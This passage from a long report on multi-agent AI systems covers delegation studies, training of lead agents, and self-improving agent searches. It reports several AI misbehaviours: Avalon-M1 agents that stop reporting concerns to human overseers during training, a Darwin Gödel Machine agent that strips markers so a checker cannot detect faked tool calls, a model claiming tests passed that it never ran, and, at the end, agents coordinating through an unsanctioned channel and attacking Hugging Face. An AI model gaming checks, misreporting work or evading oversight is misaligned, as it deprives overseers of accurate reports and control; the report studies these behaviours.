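Most systems in which models start other models have a lead agent, but neither Park and colleagues' teams nor Wang and colleagues' main teams had one. Wang and colleagues also tried adding a manager that assigned the work and collected the reports. On all three tasks for which they show results, the managed teams did worse than both teams without a manager and separate agents. When the task was to locate a source of groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while teams without a manager averaged 76.5. Workers in the managed teams had to wait for the manager and could learn from one another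 only through its messages.

The team of agents in Yang and Shi's study had a similar structure and also did badly. But the lead agents in Samway and colleagues' study did better than a single agent, and their workers were most useful when they only gathered information. A lead agent may do little harm when the work divides into separate questions, such as what a program does with a particular input, but it seems to be a handicap when one agent's discovery should immediately change what the others are doing.

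### Speed or new capability

A researcher could test whether a team has a new capability by repeatedly increasing a single agent's budget to see whether it catches up. One test should use the extra budget for longer runs and another for more separate runs, because these have different effects. In Wang and colleagues' network task, single agents improved only from 52.0 to 52.7 between the sixth and twelfth hours, while the better of two separate six-hour agents averaged 57.6. A team of two scored 57.4 after six hours, so communication between the two agents did not improve the result.

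If the single agent eventually catches up, the team was a faster or more efficient way to get the same result. Ord's $\lambda$ describes only this case. Park and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that seems to be of this kind. Coordinated agents found more software vulnerabilities than separate ones, but they used more tokens and searched more code. In the code that both had searched, they used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability.

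If the single agent's results level off below the team's, that is evidence of a new capability. The best example so far is a task in which Wang and colleagues asked agents to write fast code for a graphics chip. The best of about 100 agents working alone scored 11.8. Ten teams of ten agents averaged 13.1, and eight of them beat every agent that worked alone. More solo attempts would be unlikely to close that gap, because the solo scores bunched up just below 12.

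But the gap might depend on the model. Wang and colleagues repeated eight of the tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model. Its teams stayed ahead at every budget on three tasks, including the graphics code. On the formal proofs, where teams of the weaker model had gained the most, single agents were now about one point ahead. This fits the idea behind Kim and colleagues' rule, that a team helps most when its members often fail, even if their 45% threshold is wrong.

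The studies also don't control for some differences between teams and single agents. Wang and colleagues matched the number of agents and their hours but not their tokens, and teammates use tokens to read the forum. Teams of the small model beat single GPT-5.6 Sol agents on four of eight tasks at equal cost. However, the small model was priced by computer time and GPT-5.6 Sol by its token charges, so the comparison partly reflects how each company sets its prices.

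Park and colleagues' protocol had teammates claim different approaches, whereas five separate agents could all start with the same idea. Some of the team's advantage could therefore come from variety rather than from sharing results. A researcher could measure this by assigning different starting approaches to agents that never communicate.

Even a clear win for the team might not show that several agents are needed. A harness could give one agent the same shared log, clear its context window at regular intervals, and have it pursue the five approaches in turn. If that agent did as well as the team for the same number of tokens, the team's gain would come from good notes and fresh context windows. If it did worse, the next test would be whether the order of the work was the cause, because in the packing problem one agent could rebuild the contact rule only after a teammate had proposed it.

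## How training shapes the decision to delegate

A developer can change how a model delegates by writing instructions in a prompt or by training the model. For example, Anthropic wrote an instruction that simple fact-finding should take one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, which someone had to work out first. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the model delegates differently even when nothing in its context mentions delegation. To train the model, the developer needs examples of good delegation or a way to score finished work, but doesn't need to know which team would be best.

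When a model learns how to delegate through training, it is harder to say who designed a team of agents. Its learned tendency to delegate in certain ways is called an orchestration policy. Anyone with access to a prompt can read and delete a delegation rule in it, but people have to discover an orchestration policy by watching what the model does. Training may also matter more than the number of agents. Noam Brown credited OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result mostly to the model OpenAI had trained and very little to the use of many agents.

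### Moonshot's trained lead agent

Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how the company used parallel-agent reinforcement learning to train the model behind the first version of Agent Swarm. The lead agent has one tool that creates a subagent with a name and a system prompt, and another that sends a task to a subagent it has created.

It is hard to tell which choices deserve the reward, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem. Suppose ten subagents check an investor update and the final report is wrong. One checker may have misread a ledger while the other nine did their work well. If training made everything that all ten did less likely, it would discourage the good work along with the bad. A correct report can also lead training to reward a careless checker whose mistake happened not to matter. The problem gets worse if all the agents learn at once,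 because a brief that worked last week may fail with subagents that have since changed.

Moonshot trained only the lead agent. The subagents ran on fixed copies of the model from an earlier point in its training, and Moonshot treated their answers as observations, much like pages returned by a search tool. To save computation, it began with small models as subagents and moved to larger ones later.

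A possible drawback of freezing the subagents is that the lead agent learns to manage those particular ones. If they often misread tables, it may learn to have every table checked twice, and keep doing so after better subagents replace them.

### Paying for subagents, then stopping

A reward for good results alone might not teach a model to delegate. At first, a lead agent that writes poor briefs may do better by working alone, so training would make delegation rarer before the model had learned to do it well. Moonshot calls this serial collapse. To prevent it, the company added two terms to the reward:

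$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures how well the system did the task. The first, $r_{\text{parallel}}$, rewards the lead agent for starting subagents. With that term alone, the lead agent could earn reward by starting dozens of subagents with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The middle term, $r_{\text{finish}}$, therefore rewards the lead agent when subagents complete their subtasks. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ determine how much $r_{\text{parallel}}$ and $r_{\text{finish}}$ count.

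For illustration, suppose a correct report earns 1, each extra term is worth at most 1, and both weights start at 0.2.

| What the lead agent does | Reward at the start | Reward at the end |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Works alone, correct report | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Uses ten subagents that all finish, correct report | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Works alone, wrong report | 0 | 0 |
| Uses ten subagents that all finish, wrong report | 0.4 | 0 |

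Moonshot reduced both weights to zero over the course of training. Kimi's announcement describes this as encouraging parallel work early on and then shifting the focus to task success. By the end, starting subagents benefited the lead agent only if they improved its results.

The finish term rewards completion whether or not the work is useful, so a lead agent could collect the reward by dividing a job into trivial pieces that always finish. Reducing the term's weight to zero removes this incentive, but the lead agent may keep the habit if spawning unnecessary subagents doesn't lower its reward.

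### Critical steps

Moonshot limited how long each run could take, but it didn't count every step that every agent took. It counted critical steps, which measure how long the job takes when subagents work at the same time. A run consists of stages, and in each stage the lead agent acts and may start a group of subagents. The total is

$$\text{Critical steps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

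where $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the lead agent takes in stage $t$ and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number taken by subagent $i$. Only the longest-running subagent in each group counts.

Suppose the lead agent reads the investor update in one step and starts ten checkers in a second. The slowest checker takes 12 steps, and the lead agent then writes the report in one step:

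$$(1 + 0) + (1 + 12) + (1 + 0) = 15$$

If the other nine checkers take 8 steps each, the team takes 87 steps in total, but only 15 are critical. Starting ten more checkers wouldn't reduce the number of critical steps unless they shortened the slowest job. If the lead agent divided that job between two checkers that took 6 steps each, the longest job would take 8 steps and the number of critical steps would fall to 11. An even division of work therefore scores better on this measure.

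Counting only the longest-running subagent in each parallel stage also gives the model little reason to avoid starting extra ones. An eleventh checker that spends 8 steps repeating another subagent's work adds nothing to the count, although the user still pays for its tokens. The model could therefore keep starting too many subagents after Moonshot stopped rewarding it for doing so. A limit on the combined steps of all subagents would discourage this, but it would also remove much of the reason to work in parallel.

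Moonshot also chose tasks that suited a team, such as searching many independent sources, following several lines of reasoning that had to come together at the end, analysing long documents and downloading large numbers of files. A single agent would struggle to finish these within the limits. None of the tasks included an instruction to work in parallel, but doing so was the easiest way to succeed.

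When Moonshot tested the trained model, it used the description of the tool for assigning tasks to encourage the lead agent to "launch multiple agents concurrently whenever possible". The test results therefore reflect both the learned policy and this prompting.

### What Agent Swarm gained

On WideSearch, a test of collecting information from many sources, Agent Swarm reached the same scores 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, with a greater advantage at higher target scores. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time increased from about 1.8 to over 7 times a reference time, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times that reference.

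The swarm also scored higher on all three tests that Moonshot used:

| Test | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
| :- | :- | :- |
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

Context window limits explain part of the swarm's lead on BrowseComp. A single agent that discarded its history whenever the window filled up scored 74.9, only 3.5 points behind the swarm. The lead agent could take 15 steps and each subagent could take 100, so the swarm could do far more work than the lead agent's limit suggests. Moonshot designed its own test to reward dividing the work, so a large gain there is not surprising.

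According to Kimi, the product could make more than 1,500 tool calls and use up to 100 subagents at launch, and Kimi K2.6 raised the subagent limit to 300. These figures describe what the product allows and don't measure how many subagents the trained policy usually starts.

The lead agent's accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training. But Moonshot rewarded parallel work for part of that period, so the increase in parallel work doesn't show that the model had learned that such work was useful. The tests compared a swarm with a single agent, so they don't show how well an untrained lead agent would have done with the same subagents.

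### Trained and untrained leads in DynaFlow

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made that missing comparison in *DynaFlow*, using a different kind of training. Their lead agent can answer a question directly, use an ordinary tool, or write a JavaScript program that starts and connects subagents. The program determines what information each subagent gets and which jobs run in parallel. When the program finishes, its output and a record of each subagent's work go to the lead agent, which can write another program if something is missing.

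Li and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce examples. A stronger model, GLM-5.3 Max, wrote programs for a set of questions. Li and colleagues kept 2,257 examples that had led to correct answers and had left the actual problem-solving to subagents. They trained the lead agent on these, then continued with 712 that a language model had judged to be well designed. The judge rejected programs with any of these faults:

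- The lead agent presented its own guess to the subagents as an established fact.
- The instructions pushed a reviewer towards the answer that the lead agent expected.
- A later subagent didn't receive information that it needed from an earlier one.

The lead agent and the subagents ran on Qwen3.5-27B, and only the lead agent received training. Training made a large difference to how well the workflows worked across 688 questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The general knowledge questions came from HotpotQA, where the subagents could search the web but an agent answering directly couldn't. The second pair of columns in the table leaves those questions out.

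| How the lead agent answers | All questions, untrained | All questions, trained | Without HotpotQA, untrained | Without HotpotQA, trained |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Always directly | 71.5% | 77.2% | 81.4% | 87.7% |
| Chooses whether to delegate | 65.1% | 87.9% | 70.1% | 89.3% |
| Has to delegate | 75.9% | 88.1% | 73.6% | 90.0% |

The untrained model did worse when it could choose to delegate than when it had to answer directly. Letting a model start subagents and telling it how can therefore make it perform worse. After training, the model delegated on only about half the questions and scored almost as well as when it had to delegate every time.

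The table also shows that delegation contributed less than the headline result suggests. Excluding HotpotQA questions, the trained model got 87.7% right by answering directly, and forcing it to delegate added only 2.3 points. Training had apparently made the lead agent better at answering questions itself as well as at directing subagents. Li and colleagues report that DynaFlow beat the best competing method, in which a single agent criticises and revises its own answer, by 10.9 points. Almost all of that lead comes from HotpotQA, where the competing method had no web search. On the other 488 questions, DynaFlow got four more right.

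DynaFlow's orchestration policy came partly from another model, GLM-5.3 Max, which wrote the programs. People chose the faults that the judge looked for. The lead agent may have learned its way of dividing a problem from GLM-5.3 Max.

### Subagents that ask for a different brief

In Moonshot's method, the lead agent learns from a reward that arrives after the whole job ends. If a subagent assigned to check work wasted 40 steps because its instructions named the wrong ledger, the lead agent can't identify the cause from the reward alone, even though the subagent may have noticed the problem almost immediately.

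*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets subagents pause and request changes to their assignment from the lead agent. A subagent can request a different goal, more background, another tool or a larger budget. It reports its progress, the obstacle and the change requested, and includes evidence such as a tool error. The lead agent can revise the assignment or stop the subagent. After a revision, the subagent continues with its earlier work still in its context.

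A simple calculation shows why this could help. Suppose a subagent needs at least 50 steps to do coherent work, and a problem is equally likely to arise at any step. If the lead agent can step in only when the subagent finishes, the chance that it does so within 5 steps of the problem is at most

$$\frac{5}{50} = 10\%$$

The requests also provide training data. Suppose a checker asks for access to the contracts folder because it can't verify a claim without it. A copy of the lead agent's model rereads the original brief and judges whether the lead agent should have foreseen the need. If the user added the contract claim halfway through, the brief wasn't at fault and there is nothing to learn from it. If the lead agent should have foreseen the need, the model writes advice such as "give the checker the contracts folder as well as the ledger".

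The same model then reconsiders the original decision with this advice in its context. Training moves the decisions the lead agent makes without the advice closer to those it makes with the advice. Training also gives more weight to runs that succeeded, so the final result still affects what the agent learns.

Feng and colleagues tested the system on research, digital assistance and software engineering. Letting subagents ask for changes raised task success by an average of 9.1% over the strongest competing system. Small lead agents that were also trained with the new method succeeded 10.0% more often than those trained with other methods.

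The method relies on one model to judge its own briefs. If the model attributes a failure to the brief when a broken tool caused it, it will learn the wrong lesson, and it will learn nothing if it can't identify what was missing. When the method works, the content of the lesson comes from what happened during the job. Feng and colleagues decided what a subagent could request, but nobody had to write a rule about contracts folders.

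### One reward for the whole team

Freezing the subagents avoids the credit assignment problem, but it stops them from learning to work together. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained every agent at once and gave them all the same reward. Its lead agent, called the CEO, can hire up to eight specialists, choose their roles and tools, and fire them. All agents run on the same weights, so they differ only in their context. They share files and a message board, and each can read the full record of any teammate's work.

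The model usually attempts a task 16 times, and training compares each team's reward with the average. If the average is 60 and one team scores 70, training makes everything that team's agents wrote more likely, including the output of a specialist that contributed nothing. Over enough runs, much of this undeserved credit should cancel out, because useless work should appear in low-scoring runs as well as high-scoring ones, while helpful work should appear more often in the better runs.

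Zarov and colleagues also gave the team incentives to form and to work in parallel. Each run had a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training, and the team earned reward only for what it achieved within that limit. In runs that allowed hiring, the CEO lost reward in proportion to the number of places it left unfilled.

Training raised the average score on 16 benchmarks from 46.3% to 51.8%. That average covers single agents and teams with up to two, four and eight specialists, so it measures the effect of training in general. After training, teams with up to eight specialists scored 3.6 points higher on average than a single agent. The score rose from 23.8% to 39.0% on mathematical proofs but fell from 48.3% to 41.6% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench.

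Much of the teams' advantage came from extra computation. On the benchmarks where teams did better, a single agent that had to write as many tokens as the team got about four fifths of the gain, but took about three times as long.

The benefit depended on the model. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model, scored 2.7 points lower on average as a team in this system than as a single agent, and Inkling Small, a larger model, scored 5.2 points lower. Zarov and colleagues caution that these models may have struggled with an unfamiliar harness rather than with teamwork. Even so, the result is similar to DynaFlow's finding that an untrained model became less accurate when it could delegate.

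### Hierarchies that nobody specified

Avalon-M1 has one built-in manager, the CEO, and at first all the specialists reported to it. During training, the CEO increasingly appointed a lead engineer, and other specialists organized their work around that engineer. The table shows this and other changes during training. The figures for plans and lead roles come from software-building tasks.

| Feature of the teams | Early in training | End of training |
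| :- | :- | :- |
| Share of hires who were lead engineers | About 1% | 11% |
| Plans that split the program by component | 71% | 36% |
| Plans with one main builder, supported by testers and reviewers | 22% | 49% |
| Teams in which one agent reviewed another's work | 40% | 67% |

The habit carried over to tasks outside the training set. On EdgeBench, a collection of long research and engineering problems, lead roles rose from about 2% to 8.2% of hires.

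Economists had given reasons to expect some hierarchy. Nine agents that all talk to one another need 36 links, while a tree connects them with eight. Under a deadline, messages take time away from the task, so a team that needs fewer of them should do better. In Avalon-M1, the share of working time spent on coordination rose from 12% with one specialist to 30% with eight, which fits a tree much better than a fully connected team.

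But the theories disagreed about what a manager would do. In the economist Roy Radner's model, managers mainly summarise their subordinates' work for the level above. Avalon-M1's lead engineers mostly wrote code. They made twice as many tool calls for production as other specialists, and only 6.5% of their calls were for coordination, compared with 31% for the others. This is closer to the "surgical team" that the computer scientist Fred Brooks described, in which one person does the central work and the others support it. After training, a researcher can probably find a theory that fits whatever happened, but choosing the right one beforehand is much harder.

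### The fall in reports to people

Training also affected how often agents reported problems to humans, which the developers had not tried to change. Zarov and colleagues tested this in simulated situations, including one where a group of agents could take control from a human committee. None of the 2,400 agents did so at any point in training, but the share of runs in which an agent reported a concern to an independent inspector fell from 100% at step 50 to no more than 7% from step 100 onwards.

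In another test, other agents pressed the group to join a cyberattack. The group refused throughout, but the share of runs in which an agent reported this to the people in charge of the test fell from 77% to zero. The pattern was weaker when engineers had to decide whether to sign a false safety report. Almost all refused, but the share who told the regulator fell from 68% to below 40% before mostly recovering.

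The team may have kept problems to itself because training rewarded it for results and never for reporting problems to anyone outside the team. The experiments don't test this explanation. If it is right, the cause was an omission from the reward, which is harder for a developer to notice than an explicit term.

### How much could the developers have predicted?

In all four systems, the developers chose the tasks, how to score or select good work, and which parts would learn, but they didn't choose the resulting teams. Whether they designed those teams depends partly on how closely the teams followed from their choices.

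Some features of how models delegate followed very closely from their training. Moonshot rewarded its lead agent for starting subagents, gave it tasks too big for one agent and counted only the slowest branch when measuring how long a task took, so it is unsurprising that the model learned to work in parallel. Avalon-M1's CEO agent had an equally clear incentive to hire, since it lost reward for every unfilled position. Developers who make such choices can reasonably be said to have designed a tendency to form large teams.

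They can claim less credit for the lead engineers who wrote most of the code. The deadline made some hierarchy likely, but several kinds would have met it. A developer who hadn't thought about outside reporting could hardly have intended the fall in reports, even though the reward may have caused it.

Forecasts made before training would test claims about how training shapes delegation better than explanations made afterwards. The developers of a system like Avalon-M1 could publish the reward, the tasks and the frozen parts, then ask experts to predict how the trained teams will behave. The experts could predict how many specialists the CEO will hire when it has eight places, what share will be leads, whether the leads will write code or summaries, and how often an agent will report a problem to a person. The developers should compare these forecasts with a simple guess that the model will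 behave as it did before training, because many habits won't change.

The developers would also need to repeat training from different random starting points to see whether their choices determine the structure. Even if those choices reliably produce one structure, the developers may not be able to foresee it. For example, every run might produce lead engineers who write code when the forecasters had expected managers who summarise.

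Changing one training choice at a time would show which ones mattered. One experiment, suggested by Moonshot's method, would be to train one lead agent with a limit on critical steps and another with a limit on total steps. The second should start fewer subagents, because every subagent's steps would count toward its limit. For Avalon-M1, the developers could remove the penalty for empty places, or add a reward for reporting problems to people, which Zarov and colleagues plan to try. If reports stayed frequent throughout training with that reward, its absence would be a much more convincing explanation for the earlier decline.

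## AI services that build and reconfigure other AI services

Moonshot and the other developers wrote their own rewards and ran their own training, but AI systems can take over parts of that work. Some already write new agents, test them, and improve the tools that other agents use. Drexler, who expected this, describes AI development as a collection of services and argues that these services could keep improving AI without any machine that improves itself.

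### Drexler's account of automated AI development

Drexler reasons that if AI can eventually do every human task, it can also do AI research, because people do that now. By 2017, programs were already searching for better neural network designs and training algorithms. People had to define the range of options each program searched, and Drexler expected this to depend on human insight for some time.

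His list of development services includes interpreting requests, suggesting implementations, building and testing systems, monitoring them in use, and upgrading them from feedback. Suppose a company uses AI services to check its quarterly investor update. One service could collect the errors readers found in past updates, a second could propose new instructions for the checkers, a third could test those instructions on old drafts, and a fourth could install them. The checkers would improve every quarter without changing themselves.

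Drexler gives several reasons why this process needs no self-modifying agent, besides the difficulty of building one machine that does everything. The tasks, such as designing a chip and writing a benchmark, call for different skills and are only loosely connected, so different services can do them. A central service can also learn from the errors of a thousand checkers, while a checker that modified itself could learn only from its own. And the ability to improve AI systems would have to exist before a dangerous self-improving agent did. Developers could use that ability openly, one task at a time, and would have little reason to confine it to a single machine.

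People guide the process by setting objectives and assessing results, and they monitor the flow of information and resources so that they can intervene. Neither slows the process down. Drexler contrasts both with participation, in which a person does one of the steps and everyone else may have to wait. He limits this argument to basic research, whose results needn't affect the outside world directly, and expects applications to need much more human involvement. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he concluded that his model of AI development still fitted reality "quite well", although language models had turned out very differently from anything he had anticipated.

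How much guidance people give depends partly on how long a change lasts. A model can write a program for one task and then discard it, or a developer can save a design and reuse it in later tasks. Changes to a model's weights last longest and affect everything that runs on the model.

### Programs that last for one task

When Claude writes a workflow script, the script controls the subagents, but the harness still determines when Claude gets another turn and what text it reads. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, hands this job to the model as well. The model's output is itself a program, and the harness only runs it. If the model is to have another turn, its program has to call the model and supply the text that the model will read:

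$$\text{self-call}(\text{prefix}) = \text{eval}(\text{complete}(\text{prefix}))$$

Here "complete" has the model continue the text, and "eval" runs the result. A program that checks a sales figure might read the ledger, add one row to its own text, and make a self-call. It could also leave the row out to save space, or make thirty self-calls, one for each claim.

O'Connor defines the difference between self-programmed execution and an ordinary harness mathematically. If the system is in state $x$ and the model outputs $c$, the harness moves the system to state $h(x, c)$. The rule that maps each output to the next state is fixed if there are states the model cannot reach, whatever it writes. In self-programmed execution, the model can reach any state, or an equivalent copy of it, by writing the right program.

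Each new program contains the text of the earlier ones, so running it could repeat their actions, for example by sending the same email twice. O'Connor therefore wrote a programming language, SPELL, in which only the last expression can act on the outside world. Everything before it stays in the program as plain data.

O'Connor compared SPELL with Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness, using GPT-5.4 in both.

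| Benchmark | SPELL | Codex CLI |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Terminal-Bench 1.1, high effort | 40 of 80 | 43 of 80 |
| SWE-bench Lite, medium effort | 171 of 300 | 172 of 300 |
| LongBench v2 (questions on long texts) | 61.0% | 67.5% |
| AppWorld (using apps) | 42.1% | 63.2% |

SPELL came close on the coding tasks and cost about half as much in the Terminal-Bench comparison, partly because the model could drop old results from its context. On AppWorld, it did badly and cost more. GPT-5.4 had no training in SPELL and learned the language from a prompt, so a trained model would probably score higher.

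The model was completely free to build teams but almost never did. O'Connor saw only two attempts at delegation on the benchmarks, both probably harmful, and instructing the model to delegate didn't help. Yet GPT-5.4 could write programs that delegate when a task required them. In 19 of 24 trials, it correctly organised small games between copies of itself, such as an auction with sealed bids. When the copies had to run in the background, it succeeded in only 9 of 24 trials, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 22. Removing every restriction on composition therefore may not produce more of it, at least with a model that hasn't learned when composition helps.

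Nobody approves a SPELL program before it runs. The user chooses the first program, which can include tests or a reviewer, and decides whether later programs may take actions such as writing files. SPELL does not require a score. O'Connor points out that a programmer could have written any program the model writes, and that the model could in principle write any fixed policy, so the difference is who is responsible for writing the program.

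### Designs that later tasks reuse

A saved design can affect thousands of tasks, so it is worth testing several candidates before choosing one. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), by Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, gave this work to a language model, which they call the meta agent. Their algorithm starts with an archive of existing agents and their scores, then repeats these steps:

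1. The meta agent reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent, and writes it as a function in code.
2. It reviews its design twice to check that the idea is new.
3. Ordinary software tests the agent on sample questions. If the code fails, the meta agent can repair it up to five times.
4. The software adds the agent and its score to the archive.

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) writes this kind of loop as

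$$f_t \sim \Pi(\cdot \mid \phi(A)), \qquad s_t = \text{eval}(f_t), \qquad A \leftarrow A \cup \{(f_t, s_t)\}$$

where $A$ is the archive, $\phi$ selects the part of it that the meta agent $\Pi$ sees, and $s_t$ is the score of the new agent $f_t$. Weak agents can stay in the archive, where they may still contain a useful idea.

According to *Review Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, GPT-4 wrote the agents, the cheaper GPT-3.5 ran them, and each search cost $300 to $500. Athina AI's summary reports that the discovered agents beat existing methods by 13.6 points out of 100 on a reading test and by 14.4% on a mathematics test. Agents from the mathematics search also did better on two other sets of mathematics problems.

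This search relied less on people than the searches Drexler had described. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* argues that code can express any possible agent, so nobody has to list the options in advance. But people still supplied the test questions and the basic functions for calling a model, and the meta agent never changed.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed the fixed meta agent. They named their system after computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs can't be obtained for real AI systems, so they tested each change instead.

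The search began with one coding agent, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, an agent from the archive read the logs of its own failures, proposed a new feature, and added it to a copy of its code. The new agent then attempted 10 coding tasks. If it could no longer edit code, it didn't enter the archive. Otherwise it attempted 50 more tasks, and the most promising agents attempted 200 in total.

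High-scoring agents were more likely to become parents, but less so if they already had many offspring. As a simplification, suppose an agent's chance of being chosen is proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of offspring. An agent that scores 50% and has nine offspring gets a weight of 0.05. One that scores 30% and has none gets 0.30, so it is six times as likely to be chosen. Adjusting for offspring keeps the search from concentrating on one early success. The best agent's lineage on SWE-bench included two agents that scored lower than their parents.

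After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent could view selected lines of a file, replace single pieces of text, make several attempts at a task and have a model choose among them. Its improvements carried over to models that the search hadn't used. The result on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, comes from a separate search.

| Test and model | First agent | Best agent found |
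| :- | :- | :- |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |

During the search, the best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on a sample of 50 tasks, over seven points higher than on the full set. Some drop is likely whenever a search picks the agent with the top score. If 20 agents could each solve 30% of tasks, and their results on 50 tasks were independent, luck alone would raise the best score to about 42%.

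The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies itself in a way that Drexler could mostly accept. An agent's edits create a new agent and leave the old one unchanged in the archive. Separate software picks the parents, runs the tests and discards the failures, and neither that software nor the language model changes. Zhang and colleagues report that the system evaluated its modifications without human intervention. People chose the benchmark, confined the agents to an isolated environment and kept a record of every change, which amounts to guiding and monitoring the process without participating in it.

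Drexler's view fits less well with the finding that gains soon tapered off when the first agent made all the modifications, as a fixed meta agent would. Agents that had become better at coding also seem to have been better at developing other agents. Drexler could reply that a development service needs upgrades like any other, and that the developer and the product needn't be the same program. Researchers could test this by having the best agent so far modify all the others. If that worked as well as self-modification, then self-modification would add nothing beyond a better developer.

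Later systems have moved more choices into the search. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole lineage is. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a software problem, so it can make changes without first running a long search.

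A much smaller change, such as rewording a tool's description, can also help. Anthropic built an agent that tried a faulty tool dozens of times and then rewrote the description so that later agents could avoid the problems it had found. Those agents finished their tasks in 40% less time, though neither the tool nor the models had changed. This resembles the upgrade service in Drexler's account, since one agent gathers the experience and others benefit.

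Anthropic still considered human testing essential. Its testers noticed that early research agents preferred websites built to rank highly in search results over more authoritative sources, such as academic papers. Automated tests had missed this. Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the prompts.

### Changes to the models themselves

Zhang and colleagues envisaged agents that rewrite their own training scripts to produce new models, but left this for later because training is expensive and complicated. In the systems described so far, people chose what to train for, as Moonshot did with its reward, even when other models supplied examples or judged the results. No agent decided on its own to replace the model it ran on.

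*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that Drexler's 2019 report neglected foundation models, which developers train once and use for many tasks. Updating a foundation model affects much more than a similar change would have in the world Drexler described. When a translator and a route planner run on the same model, an update changes both, along with any lead agent that coordinates them and any checker that reviews their work.

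Predicting how a new model will affect a particular service is also hard. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, switching from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered the simple initial agent's score by one point but raised the evolved agent's by 9.5. A developer who tested the new model only in the initial agent would have seen no benefit from the upgrade.

### Is the score the design?

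Zhang and colleagues chose a benchmark, and the search kept whatever did well on it. This produced an agent that makes several attempts and compares them, which they had not asked for. Choosing the benchmark could count as designing the agent, much as a plant breeder designs a rose by choosing which plants to breed.

The results give this view some support. The agent from the Polyglot search scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, barely above the first agent's 20.0% and far below the 50.0% of the agent from the SWE-bench search. A different score led to a very different agent, although the two searches also used different models for testing. The SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent from Polyglot's own search, so some of its improvements helped on both benchmarks.

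But a score can only rank designs that already exist. Here, a language model read the failure logs and proposed each feature, whereas a breeder waits for chance to produce a new variety. The model is therefore closer to being a designer than a random mutation is.

A search can also satisfy a score in an unforeseen way. Zhang and colleagues found an example when they used their system to reduce a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a very long context, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without making the call. In one case, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none of them.

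The harness put special markers in the log whenever an agent really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text meant that the model was imitating a tool call. Scores ran from 0 to 2, and an agent got 2 if it showed no imitation and used tools every time it called the model. Zhang and colleagues told the agents not to change the markers and hid the code that checked for them.

Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent, but the fault remained. It had removed the markers from the log, so the checker could no longer detect imitation. Agent 96 scored 1.67 and had reduced the fault to some extent without such a trick, so a developer who chose by score alone would have picked the wrong agent.

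It isn't clear that the model was trying to cheat. A comment in agent 114's code describes the change as a switch to a more structured log, and programmers often do this sort of tidying. The search would have favoured the change whatever the model intended. But Zhang and colleagues found that agents exploited the score more often when they could see the checking code.

People who think the score is the design could say that Zhang and colleagues designed a bad test but are still the designers. This is a good reason to hold them answerable for the test, but a weaker reason to attribute agent 114's log to them, because they had explicitly told the agents to leave the markers alone. They determined what the search would reward, and the model found a way to earn that reward that contradicted their instructions.

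This also affects Drexler's division of human roles. If people guide development mainly through a score, they have to monitor for whatever it misses. Zhang and colleagues could do this because the search ran for only 150 rounds and the archive recorded every edit. A company whose services changed one another thousands of times a day couldn't read all the changes. Drexler suggests using other AI systems as critics, but a critic that relied on the same markers would also have given agent 114 a perfect score. Developers could instead hold back a second measure that the search never uses, such as a human count of imitated tool calls in a sample of logs, and check the winning agent against it before deploying it.

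## Coordination that no developer permitted: the July 2026 agents

Cursor's planners, Claude's subagents and the specialists in Avalon-M1 worked through channels that developers had built for them. OpenAI had meant each of its agents to work alone, but in July 2026 about 1,200 of them organised themselves through a channel that nobody had provided for that purpose. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, the public repository of AI models.

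Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One was a technical report by OpenAI. The other was *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study of the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

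### From separate runs to a shared board

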